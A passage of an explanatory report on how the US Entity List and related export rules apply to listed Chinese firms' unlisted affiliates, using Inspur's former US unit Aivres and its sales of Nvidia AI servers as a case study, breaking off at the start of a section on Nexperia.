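# Can listing a company control where its chips end up? The US Entity List, unlisted affiliates and AI hardware

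## What an Entity List entry restricts and what it leaves open

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutions and individuals. Anyone who wants to supply a listed party with specified goods, software or technology needs a licence first. This applies to sellers in any country, as long as US export rules cover the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first published the list in February 1997. At first, the list covered parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction (diversion means moving a controlled item to an unauthorised user, place or use). The grounds for listing have since widened to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

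The Entity List has become one of the main US tools for trying to keep advanced computing hardware from particular Chinese firms. Large AI models run on specialised processors, which mostly reach users inside servers, often through assemblers, distributors and data-centre operators. A large technology group may consist of dozens of separately incorporated companies in several countries, and a listing names some of them. Whether it controls where the chips end up depends on what the listing legally applies to.

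### Who decides, and what an entry contains

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides on changes to the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and its other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee adds an entry by majority vote but can remove or change one only by unanimous vote. Changes to the list are also exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments, so a firm can learn of its listing on the day it takes effect.

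The standard of evidence for listing is fairly low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The party need not have broken any US export rule. The central provision, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, gives examples that range from supporting terrorism to obstructing an end-use check. In these checks, officials visit to confirm that an exported item is in the place, and put to the use, that the exporter declared. A firm can be listed because its own government refuses to let the inspectors in. A listed firm may ask the committee to remove it, but the restrictions stay in force while the committee considers the request.

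Each entry is listed under a country and gives the party's name, any aliases, and addresses. Two further columns contain the restrictions. One gives the licence requirement, which for many firms covers every item subject to US export rules and for others covers only certain categories. The other gives BIS's policy for reviewing licence applications, most commonly a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions, which exporters can often use instead of obtaining an individual licence, are almost never available for listed parties.

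In the September 2025 rule, BIS added 32 entities. Seven were a cluster of Chinese chip companies, and four of those have "Fudan Microelectronics" in their names: one each for Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and a Hong Kong company that BIS entered under China, Singapore and Taiwan. BIS had to name each of the seven, and it gave them all the same licence requirement, for all covered items, with a presumption of denial. Under the rule's grace period, goods already on their way on 12 September could still be delivered without a new licence up to 14 October. A listing applies from its date onward and does not recall hardware that a firm already holds.

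An alias carries the same restrictions as the main entry, and a listed firm remains restricted wherever it operates, even at addresses the entry does not include. Renaming the same legal entity therefore does not free it, though a seller's screening software may well miss the new name. BIS can also list an address with no name attached, for instance when several listed firms share premises. The licence requirement then applies to every company that uses the address.

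### Which goods, and which movements

A listing restricts only items "subject to the EAR". The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use items, and BIS's *Part 734* sets out their scope. Four groups of goods fall within it:

- anything physically in the United States, including goods in transit
- anything of US origin, wherever in the world it now is
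- foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content
- certain foreign-made goods that somebody produced with specified US technology, software or equipment

The threshold for the third group is usually 25 percent of the item's value, but 10 percent for a few heavily restricted countries. It is zero for some products, such as high-performance foreign-made computers that contain certain US-origin chips and are bound for a group of countries called Computer Tier 3.

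The second group accounts for much of the list's reach. A US-made processor remains subject to US export rules when a Malaysian distributor buys it, and when that distributor's customer resells it. The rules therefore cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another (BIS, *§ 734.14 Reexport*), and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within a single foreign country (BIS, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*). Transferring a server to a new user in the same Shenzhen building can therefore require a US licence.

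An Entity List entry does not restrict sales that stay inside the United States. BIS does not forbid selling hardware to a listed firm's representative in California, for example, but a seller who knows that the buyer means to take it abroad without permission commits a violation. The list also excludes US persons, including companies incorporated in the United States. A listed Chinese group's American subsidiary therefore cannot itself be listed, though its exports are subject to the same rules as anyone else's.

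An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may trade without a licence unless some provision requires one, and most ordinary goods can go to most places freely. An Entity List entry adds a licence requirement for one recipient, covering goods that might otherwise need no licence.

### Controls on the recipient and controls on the item

Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on five facts: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and whether the transaction involves certain kinds of support, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. The Entity List deals with the recipient, while other parts of the EAR cover the other four facts whether or not anyone involved is on a list.

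For AI hardware, controls based on the item and its destination country are at least as important as the list. BIS classifies the most powerful AI chips, and servers that contain them, by technical performance, and sending one to China requires a licence whether or not the buyer is listed. The law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that on 16 November 2026 BIS added further controls on advanced chips and on some uses of foreign data centres through remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them.

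A control on an item applies to every buyer in a given country, but not to items below the technical threshold. An Entity List entry can also cover less advanced goods, even a network cable if the entry covers all items, but it applies only when the listed firm has a role in the deal. BIS reminds exporters that removing a firm from the list lifts only the additional requirement the listing imposed, and that all controls based on the item, the country and the use remain in place.

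The licence requirement applies when a listed firm is "a party to the transaction", which under the regulation means the purchaser, intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), ultimate consignee or end user. The seller therefore needs a licence even if the listed firm is not the final user, for example when a listed logistics company delivers a server that an unlisted hospital has bought, or when a listed firm buys a server and has it delivered to somebody else.

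### Foreign-made chips and the footnotes

Taiwanese and Korean factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so the EAR would miss most of them if it covered only American goods. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some items made abroad. An item can become subject to the EAR under this rule if specified US technology or software was used directly to make it, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. The rule has several versions, the oldest of which test both the product and its destination country. The versions tied to the Entity List replace the country with a named firm, and BIS marks these firms with a numbered footnote in their entries.

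Footnote 4 matters most for AI computing. BIS applied it to only two of the seven companies in the September 2025 cluster, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, saying they were involved in producing high-performance chips, including for AI. Footnote 1 works in nearly the same way, but its list of technologies is slightly shorter and it allows licence exceptions, while the footnote 4 provision mentions none. Footnote 5 concerns chip-making equipment, and footnote 3 concerns military and procurement networks for Russia and Belarus.

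A footnote extends an ordinary listing to more goods. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American equipment to make a processor designed in Taiwan. If no other rule brings that processor under the EAR, the foundry can sell it to a firm with an ordinary listing without a US licence, but it needs one if the firm's entry carries footnote 4.

The second addition extends the rule beyond the four roles described above. The rule also applies when the supplier knows that the foreign-made item will go into, or help to produce or develop, any part or equipment "produced, purchased, or ordered" by the footnoted firm. For example, a chip supplier needs a licence to sell to an unlisted assembler if it knows that the assembler is filling a footnoted firm's order for servers, even though the footnoted firm has no role in the chip sale. This is the closest the Entity List comes to controlling a product further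 down its supply chain, and it still depends on what the supplier knows.

### Where a listed firm ends

BIS listed seven names for the Fudan cluster because it applies a "legally distinct" standard. A listing covers the named legal entity and its branches and operating divisions, which have no separate legal existence. It does not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents, sister companies or other affiliates, even those the listed firm wholly owns. Such a company is an unlisted affiliate if it is not on the list itself.

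The test is about form. Two offices may share a brand, a chief executive and a canteen, and the one with its own certificate of incorporation is outside the listing while the one without it is inside. BIS has been frank about the consequence. In the preamble to its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), it wrote that this approach "can enable diversionary schemes", because a listed firm can set up a new company faster than a committee can list it. That rule would extend a listing to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it within six weeks. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), so for the present the older standard governs. (A reader who looks up the regulation can easily be misled here: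 in April 2026 BIS's online text of the foreign direct product rules still printed the 50 percent wording, with the suspension five months old.)

The older standard is still easier to comply with, because a seller can check names against a published list. Under an ownership test, the seller has to find out who owns a private company, in a jurisdiction that may not disclose shareholders.

It is unclear how the standard applies to foreign branches because BIS's statements about them are hard to reconcile. In its FAQs, BIS treats a branch as part of the listed firm "by definition" and mentions no limit by country. But in the preamble to the Affiliates Rule, BIS described its past practice as covering units that were not legally distinct and were in the same country as the listed firm. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes a BIS answer to the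 same effect, that before the rule a listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia was generally outside the listing unless BIS had listed the office too. Exporters who are unsure about a company with some tie to a listed firm can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, and a seller inclined to treat a foreign branch as unlisted would be wise to do so.

### Knowledge and red flags

A legally separate affiliate is protected only while it acts for itself. If an unlisted company serves as an agent, front or shell for a listed firm, to obtain items the listed firm could not, BIS regards the unlisted company as probably in violation of several provisions. These include the ban on causing or aiding a violation, and General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS applies the same reasoning to a front that has no corporate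 tie to the listed firm.

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The EAR definition, which the law firm MassPoint quotes in a discussion of banks' duties, includes "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts, or from wilful avoidance of them. A seller who has guessed the answer and takes care not to ask is, for legal purposes, a seller who knows. BIS's training slides reduce the point to ["Don't self-blind"]

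A red flag is a circumstance that should make a seller stop and inquire. BIS's examples include a customer who does not understand the product but wants it anyway, one who declines routine installation or training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Others include a buyer at the same address as a listed firm and a buyer whose name nearly matches an entry. In the Affiliates Rule's preamble, BIS added significant minority ownership by a listed firm and overlapping board members. A red flag does not itself forbid the sale, but it obliges the seller to find out more. A seller who ships without resolving it will struggle to claim ignorance later.

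BIS can also make the judgement for the seller. Under § 744.11, it may individually notify a company that sales of specified items to a certain customer need a licence, because of an unacceptable risk that the customer is a front for a listed firm. BIS can do this without adding the customer to the public list, so sellers who have not had the notice may go on supplying the same customer in good faith.

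Most of this depends on somebody noticing in time, which nobody did in one case from the September 2025 listings. BIS listed two companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai), for acquiring American chip-making equipment on behalf of two units of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The December 2020 rule that BIS cited as restricting those units already prohibited anyone from buying the equipment for them without a licence. The new listings stop the two intermediaries from doing so again under their own names, but the notice does not mention recovering the equipment.

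### Supply to a listed firm and purchases from one

An Entity List entry does very little to restrict purchases from a listed firm. BIS states that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases from that entity". BIS has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States. Its licence requirements apply to shipments of items subject to the EAR, and many of a listed firm's own products may not be subject to it.

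The Entity List is an export-licensing measure. A listed firm can still sell servers, chips or memory abroad, collect payment through a bank, and spend the money on research, unless another law prohibits it. The Treasury's better-known sanctions are broader. US persons may not deal at all with the property of anyone on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, whether as buyer, seller or banker.

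Buying from a listed firm carries risk when the goods are themselves subject to the EAR. If the firm offers American processors for resale, the buyer should ask how it got them, because every one it received after being listed should have been licensed. A buyer who knows that they were not licensed is dealing in goods obtained through a violation. A chip that the listed firm designed itself and had made in a factory that relies on American equipment is a harder case. It may be subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, and if so, its history matters to everyone who later handles it.

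### One server, four buyers

In this example, a seller outside the United States has an AI server subject to the EAR. Firm L is on the Entity List, with a licence requirement for all items and a presumption of denial. L owns 60 percent of company S and 33 percent of company A, both foreign and separately incorporated. R is an independent foreign reseller. S, A and R are not on any list and do not trade from a listed address, and no restricted use such as weapons work is involved.

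The answer depends on the server as well as the buyer. Suppose there are two server models, a basic one with chips that need no licence for the country in question and an advanced one with chips that do.

| Buyer | Basic model | Advanced model | Either model, if the seller knows it is for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Licence, because of the listing | Licence, because of the listing and the chip | Same as before |
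| S (L owns 60%) | No licence | Licence, because of the chip only | Licence, because of the listing |
| A (L owns 33%) | No licence | Licence, because of the chip only | Licence, because of the listing |
| R (independent) | No licence | Licence, because of the chip only | Licence, because of the listing |

In the two middle columns, S faces the same licence requirements as R, even though L owns a majority of it. L's holding does affect how much care the seller should take. BIS encourages anyone who knowingly supplies an affiliate of L to check that it is a separate legal entity and that the goods will not go on to L. If the Affiliates Rule came back into force, S would face the same licence requirements as L. The requirements for A would not change unless L and other listed parties together held at least 50 percent of its shares.

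In the last column, the licence requirement does not depend on shareholding. If the server is for L, L is its end user and therefore a party to the transaction, even if the invoice names another company. The seller then needs the same licence as for a direct sale to L, which BIS will presumably refuse. For the advanced model, this requirement is in addition to the licence that the chip already required, and a licence that BIS granted for R's own use would not cover delivery to L.

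Suppose instead that the seller has no such knowledge, has met no red flag and sells the basic model to R, and R sells it to L a month later. The second sale is a re-export or in-country transfer of an item subject to the EAR to a listed firm, so R needs a licence. The rule covers this sale, but enforcement depends on US officials finding out about a transaction between two foreign companies, perhaps in a country where they cannot inspect anything.

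The listing does not stop R from buying servers from L. If L built them from parts outside the EAR, R needs no US licence to buy them or to resell them to S, A or anyone else. If they contain American processors, R has to ask how L obtained them.

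## Inspur and Aivres: a listed server maker and its renamed American affiliate

Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's processors, closely resembles Company A in the example above, in which a listed firm holds 33 percent of the shares. According to press accounts, Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker on the Entity List, holds an interest of about one third in Aivres. But Aivres is American and Company A was foreign, and that difference matters more than the size of the stake.

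### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List in March 2023 over its alleged work on supercomputers for the Chinese military. The group's server company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and owned a distribution business in California called Inspur Systems. According to Asia Times, the company named its wholly owned American unit as Inspur Systems in an earlier filing and as Aivres Systems Inc. in its interim report of August 2023.

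Shipping records narrow down the date of the name change a little. Panjiva's *Inspur Systems Inc*, a page in a commercial trade database, has entries from late June 2023 for shipments from a Shandong company with the Inspur name to the California firm under its old name (misspelt "Inspure"). The new name therefore probably came into use that summer, though freight paperwork can lag behind a legal name change. The Entity List does not restrict shipments like these, which went from China to the United States.

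The business seems to have carried on much as before. Reporters from The New York Times later found that the sign on the Silicon Valley office had changed from Inspur to Aivres soon after the listing. The company kept the same premises and workforce and continued to serve its Chinese parent's global business, according to the news agency IANS's summary of the newspaper's findings, *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026).

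The new name did not change the California company's legal position, because BIS had not listed it, but it probably mattered a good deal in practice. A supplier that screens customers by name would have found a near match for "Inspur Systems" and had to ask about the connection, while "Aivres" produces no match. There is also an innocent explanation, since a company that shares its name with a listed group will lose customers who are entitled to buy from it. The order of events fits either motive, and neither Inspur nor Aivres answered the Times's questions.

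The second change, in the accounts, has had less attention than the sign. In April 2024, Inspur Electronic Information published its annual report for 2023, and Asia Times found no mention in it of Aivres or any American operations. A columnist for the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, quoted by Asia Times, says Aivres had stopped being a subsidiary of the company and become a sister company. Little more than a year earlier, public evidence had shown that the two shared a name and that Inspur fully owned the American business.

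This matters because a publicly traded parent's annual report is one of the few places where an outsider can learn who owns a private company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had called on BIS in December 2023 to map how listed firms are owned, but four months later the ownership of Inspur's American business had become harder to trace.

In March 2025 BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries, but not Aivres. *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* (AP News, 2025) reports that the six were part of a larger batch of Chinese technology firms that US officials accused of seeking American know-how for military use. As with the Fudan cluster, each company needed its own entry.

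The Entity List excludes companies incorporated in the United States, so BIS could not have added Aivres however strongly it suspected the company. Aivres's omission therefore need not have been the oversight or favour that some commentary takes it to be.

### What the trade records establish

Most of what is publicly known about Aivres's later sales comes from a New York Times investigation of 6 September 2026, *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips*. Its reporters analysed thousands of shipping records with ImportGenius, a company that sells trade data, and reviewed corporate documents and supply contracts. They also visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California, and spoke to more than a dozen current and former officials, technology executives and industry analysts.

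They found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow into China, made up more than $3 billion of the total.

Two cloud companies with operations in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, received Blackwell machines and provide AI computing to Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Kommersant's summary of a CBS News report (2026). In an earlier investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, New York Times reporters had already used ImportGenius data to trace most of Megaspeed's chips to the US arm of a listed Chinese firm.

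Each of Panjiva's entries for Inspur Systems lists a date, a supplier, a customer and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for a cargo), along with 43 other fields. From enough entries, an analyst can establish that Aivres shipped machines of a stated kind and value to a named buyer. The entries do not establish final use, because the buyer's name does not identify a person who logs in to the machine from another country, and a record made at the port does not show whether the machine is still in the same building six months later. The descriptions and values also come from the parties to the shipment, who may have reasons to be vague.

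The dollar totals are therefore the most certain of the Times's findings. The finding that the servers ultimately worked for Alibaba and ByteDance is slightly less certain, because it also depends on the contracts, visits and interviews. It is still quite believable, since serving such customers is ordinary business and, as the next case shows, the parties do not always hide it.

The totals are more likely to be too low than too high. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026), which did a similar exercise with Southeast Asian trade data, counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and concluded that its figures almost certainly understated the true volume. It found records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their value equals about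 a quarter of one percent of Aivres's reported exports. This comparison is a poor guide to the real scale of diversion, because people who smuggle chips have every reason not to declare them, but it does show how little onward trade appears in public records.

For the same reason, readers should be wary of the IANS summary's claim that the Aivres exports went to Southeast Asia and then into China. Other accounts of the same investigation say most of the machines are in Southeast Asian data centres and serve Chinese customers from there. US law has treated a machine that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia very differently from one in a Chinese server room, even though the two may do identical work.

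The Times did find a trail leading into China, described most fully in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times' *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026). A Chinese company called Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, and over 1,500 of them had prices that matched high-end AI equipment. Maginfra has no direct tie to Inspur on paper, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. Chinese universities, some engaged in defence research, had sought or obtained servers built by Maginfra and Inspur that contained advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a division of a Chinese state-owned bank.

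William George, research director at ImportGenius, told the Times that these signs made it hard not to think of a state-backed network for getting around export controls. He may be right, but a server's price is only indirect evidence of which chip is inside, and an address and some former employees are only indirect evidence of who controls a company. Liberty Times also describes Maginfra as a separate supply chain from the one that served the cloud companies, and its account does not establish that Aivres built the machines Maginfra imported.

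### Thirty-two racks in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one Aivres sale in much finer detail, from Silicon Valley to Jakarta, in an article of 12 November 2025. Mayer Brown's notice *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) lists the article by date and title. The Journal quoted Thea Kendler, a partner at Mayer Brown, a law firm.

Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia in the United States and built them into 32 GB200 racks. Each rack is a cabinet of servers wired together so that its 72 Blackwell chips can work on one job, for a total of 2,304 chips. Aivres sold the racks for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

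Indosat, which Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong own jointly, agreed to buy the racks only once it had a major client for them, and Aivres helped it find that client. Representatives of Shanghai's Fudan University, where INF's founder Qi Yuan directs an AI institute, also took part in the negotiations. These details come from a repost of ZeroHedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, which summarizes the Journal's article, so they warrant a little caution. If these details are right, Aivres knew before it shipped anything that a Chinese company would use the machines. By October 2025 the racks had reached Indonesia and technicians were setting them up.

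Lawyers nevertheless described the arrangement as entirely legal, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reported. Their conclusion makes sense if one takes the deal one transfer at a time:

- Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place inside the United States, so it was not an export.
- Aivres's sale to Indosat was an export, but it went to an Indonesian company in Indonesia and not to China or to a listed firm.
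- INF Tech rented computing time. The racks stayed in Indonesia, and US rules at the time controlled the movement of chips far more than their use over a network.

The third step troubles US legislators. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of a bill to change the law, complained that under the law at the time BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on such chips remotely. BIS added controls on some remote uses only in November 2026, a year after the Journal's article.

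The lawyers said the arrangement was lawful so long as INF did not use the chips to help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. US rules restrict support for those uses whoever the customer is. The public evidence on whether INF meets this condition comes mainly from the companies' own statements. INF said that it avoids military work and follows US export rules, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that his company treats every foreign client alike once a deal has met the regulations, and that INF never has physical access to the chips. Sinha's second point supports the legal case quite well, since it means that nobody re-exported the racks, but it doesn't show what INF runs on them.

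The Indosat deal supplied China with computing power rather than the server racks themselves. If the racks had gone there without a licence, the lawyers could not have called the arrangement legal. Several retellings blur this distinction. PC Gamer's headline describes the chips as making their way to China, and Asia Times writes that the Journal reported that Aivres-built servers "were diverted into China".

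Indosat paid a little over $3 million a rack. At that rate, the $3 billion of Blackwell machines in the Times's records would be about 960 racks, or some 69,000 chips, about 30 times the Indosat sale. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Blackwell chips also come in smaller servers at other prices.

### Three reasons the listing did not apply

The first is that Aivres is an American company buying from another American company. The Entity List does not cover sales that stay inside the United States, so Nvidia would not have needed a licence under the list to deliver to Aivres in California, even if Inspur had owned all of Aivres.

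*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026) covers both Aivres and RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre firm whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen. Nvidia's public filings class its sales to RiCloud as domestic, according to Hamza Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), and RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation. RiCloud's case involves no renamed affiliate or listed parent, which suggests that domestic sales are a separate gap in the controls.

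The chips become subject to export controls again when Aivres ships a server abroad, because Aivres is then the exporter and needs any licence that the shipment requires. The domestic sale in effect moves the duty to check from Nvidia to Aivres. This can work with an ordinary distributor, but it is less reassuring when the company doing the checking used to share a name, and may still share an owner, with a listed firm.

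The second reason is that Aivres Systems Inc. is a separate corporation, so the entry for Inspur Group does not cover it. Journalists sometimes call it Inspur's "US branch", which is legally misleading because the entry would cover a true branch.

Third, published accounts disagree about Inspur's stake. Asia Times, citing the Journal, says that Inspur holds 33 percent of Aivres. PC Gamer, retelling the same article, says that Aivres "operates under a parent company that is one-third-owned by Inspur". PC Gamer's version is more reliable because it is more specific, and a hurried writer could easily leave out a holding company but is unlikely to invent one. The best reading is therefore that Inspur owns about a third of Aivres's parent.

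The two versions are equivalent for most purposes. If the parent owns all of Aivres, Inspur's indirect interest is also a third, and if the parent owns less, the interest is smaller. Either way, Inspur's interest is below the 50 percent at which BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule would extend a listing to an affiliate, so the rule would not cover Aivres unless other listed parties held enough of the remaining shares to make up the difference.

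A larger Inspur stake would not have brought Aivres under the Affiliates Rule, which extends listings only to foreign companies. Much of the commentary overlooks this and considers only whether the stake reached 50 percent. Even if Inspur had held 90 percent and the rule had been in force, Nvidia could still have sold to Aivres in California without a licence under that rule. If Aivres's parent is a foreign company, a majority stake in the parent could have meant that shipments to it needed a licence, but the sales in question did not go to the parent.

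The owners of the other two thirds are not publicly known. Some Chinese commentators say that China Greatwall Technology Group, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres. Asia Times notes that they cite no official announcement, and full control by Greatwall would be hard to reconcile with a one-third interest for Inspur. CBS News calls Aivres Chinese-owned, and the Times calls it a subsidiary of Inspur. Both descriptions imply more than a one-third stake, so either other Chinese investors hold much of the remainder or the journalists are describing influence rather than shares. It is reasonably clear only that Inspur's stake fell, from full ownership in August 2023 to a reported minority interest by November 2025.

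### How the sales could still be unlawful

The three reasons protect Aivres only if it was acting for itself. According to IANS's summary of its investigation, the Times pointed to the ban on buying restricted products on behalf of a listed firm. If Inspur was the real purchaser or end user of machines that Aivres exported, each export needed a licence because of the listing.

Some of the published facts point that way. Aivres kept the same offices and staff after the listing, and the Times describes it as continuing its Chinese parent's work of building a global network to supply computing power to China's AI industry. A prosecutor would want to know who negotiated the supply contracts, who set the prices, and whether anyone in California could turn down an order from Inspur's headquarters.

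A serious difficulty with the theory is that the Entity List restricts supplying goods to Inspur but does not forbid Inspur to profit from someone else's sales. Suppose that Aivres bought chips from Nvidia, sold servers to a Malaysian data centre, and paid a third of its profits up the ownership chain to Inspur. Inspur would have gained from American technology in the way the listing was presumably meant to prevent, without receiving any controlled items. Shared staff and a common history make it more plausible that Aivres was Inspur's agent, but they do not show that Inspur bought or used a particular shipment.

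Investigators would have a much simpler case if they had evidence that Aivres machines had gone into China. Sending a Blackwell server there requires a licence because of the chip, whoever the buyer is, so they would not need to prove anything about Inspur's shareholding or instructions. If Maginfra's imports included Aivres machines with restricted chips, someone violated the chip controls, and if Maginfra was also buying for Inspur, someone violated the Entity List restrictions as well. Neither link has been publicly established.

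A violation at the start of the chain would also affect companies further along it. Under General Prohibition 10, a data-centre operator that learned of an unlawful export could not simply keep renting out the machine.

In reply to the Times, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that the company does not support the diversion of its products, sells to well-known partners, and works with them to ensure that all sales comply with US export rules. As reported in the press, his statement does not dispute the export figures or address Aivres's ties to Inspur. Nvidia may well consider those ties irrelevant, since knowing that a customer has a listed shareholder does not mean knowing that it plans an illegal export. Faisal notes that CBS News did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

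Inspur, Aivres, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Times, and Megaspeed gave no comment, according to Liberty Times. Aivres also did not respond to the Journal in 2025. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, declined to comment on the AI servers Aivres sells that use AMD technology.

Federal officials have begun to look into Aivres's business, according to four officials who spoke to the Times anonymously because they were not allowed to discuss the matter. The newspaper could not establish how far the inquiry had got. Such an inquiry can end in a prosecution, a private warning or nothing, and officials rarely announce the last two.

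In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Finance (2026), the ranking members of two congressional committees opened an investigation in November 2026 into how the Commerce Department approved licences for Nvidia to sell less advanced chips to Chinese companies. They asked the department to preserve its records on Nvidia's licence applications. Those records are unlikely to reveal much about sales like Nvidia's to Aivres, because those sales did not require a licence.

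Investors seem to have taken the risk to Aivres seriously. Shares in Inspur Electronic Information fell 3.8 percent on the Monday after the Times article. The Eastmoney columnist argued that action against Aivres would cut the wider Inspur group off from a supply of Nvidia chips that has given it time to move to Chinese ones. He also argued, somewhat inconsistently, that Inspur Electronic Information's shares should not suffer, because Aivres was no longer its subsidiary.

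Nvidia does not seem to have reduced its dealings with Aivres. In May 2026 it had named Aivres among more than 20 companies going into full production of servers for its next generation of AI technology. In late November, almost three months after the Times published its findings, Nvidia still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest tier of its programme.

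## The 50 percent ownership rule and its test at Nexperia

With the Affiliates Rule, BIS tried to use a single ownership test to close the gap between listed firms and their unlisted affiliates. The rule was in force for only six weeks in autumn 2025, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. Most of that evidence comes from Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by Wingtech, a Chinese group on the Entity List.

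### How the rule counts shares

BIS copied the test from the Treasury. The Treasury's sanctions office treats a company as blocked if people on its sanctions list own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed. The office has added different owners' stakes together since August 2014, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. A company is therefore blocked if two listed people each own 25 percent of it.

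BIS published its own version in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). It covers any foreign company in which listed parties own, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate, 50 percent or more". Exactly half is enough, so the rule covers a 50-50 joint venture between a listed firm and a partner with no connection to any list.

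To decide whether a company is "indirectly" owned, BIS applies the test to one company at a time, starting from the top of the chain. Once a company reaches 50 percent, BIS treats it as if it were listed itself and counts its whole holding in the next company. If it falls short, its holdings don't count. So if a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, BIS treats the third as 50 percent owned, rather than multiplying the stakes to get 25 percent.

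In these examples, L and M are listed firms, and P and T are foreign companies that are not on any list.

| Who owns what | The count | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| L owns 30% of T, M owns 25% of T | T: 30 + 25 = 55 | T |
| L owns 50% of P, P owns 50% of T | P: 50. T: all of P's 50 counts | P and T |
| L owns 33% of P, P owns 100% of T | P: 33. T: none of P's 100 counts | Neither |
| L owns 33% of P, M owns 17% of P, P owns 100% of T | P: 33 + 17 = 50. T: all of P's 100 counts | P and T |
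| L owns 50% of P, L and P each own 25% of T | P: 50. T: 25 + 25 = 50 | P and T |

Oddly, the rule covers T in the second row, where L's economic interest is only 25 percent, but not in the third row, where it is 33 percent. This is because the rule tests whether listed parties hold at least half of the shares at each step, a rough stand-in for whether they could direct the company. Press accounts of Inspur's interest in Aivres describe the same structure as the third row.

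Restrictions pass down a chain of ownership but not up it, so the rule does not cover a listed firm's unlisted parent. It also does not cover the parent's other subsidiaries, unless listed parties own at least half of them by some other route. BIS does advise caution with parents. If a company trades from a listed address but is not itself named on the list, the licence requirement applies to it but not to the companies it owns elsewhere. BIS reasoned that many such addresses belong to company-registration or logistics firms, whose other clients' subsidiaries may pose no particular risk.

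The rule leaves out American affiliates such as Aivres, whatever the size of the stake. Its operative wording is "any foreign entity", and in a table of worked cases BIS wrote, of US companies owned by listed firms, that the rule "applies only to foreign companies".

According to the same table, only three entries had previously covered a listed firm's branches worldwide, and the Affiliates Rule would make every entry cover branches anywhere outside the United States. A listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia, for example, would be covered without its own entry. This would remove the uncertainty about branches under the older standard.

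BIS extended the same test to its list of military end users and to people under certain Treasury sanctions. It excluded the Unverified List, which names firms whose end-use checks BIS could not complete, because a parent's failed check does not mean that its subsidiary has failed one.

### Which owner's terms apply

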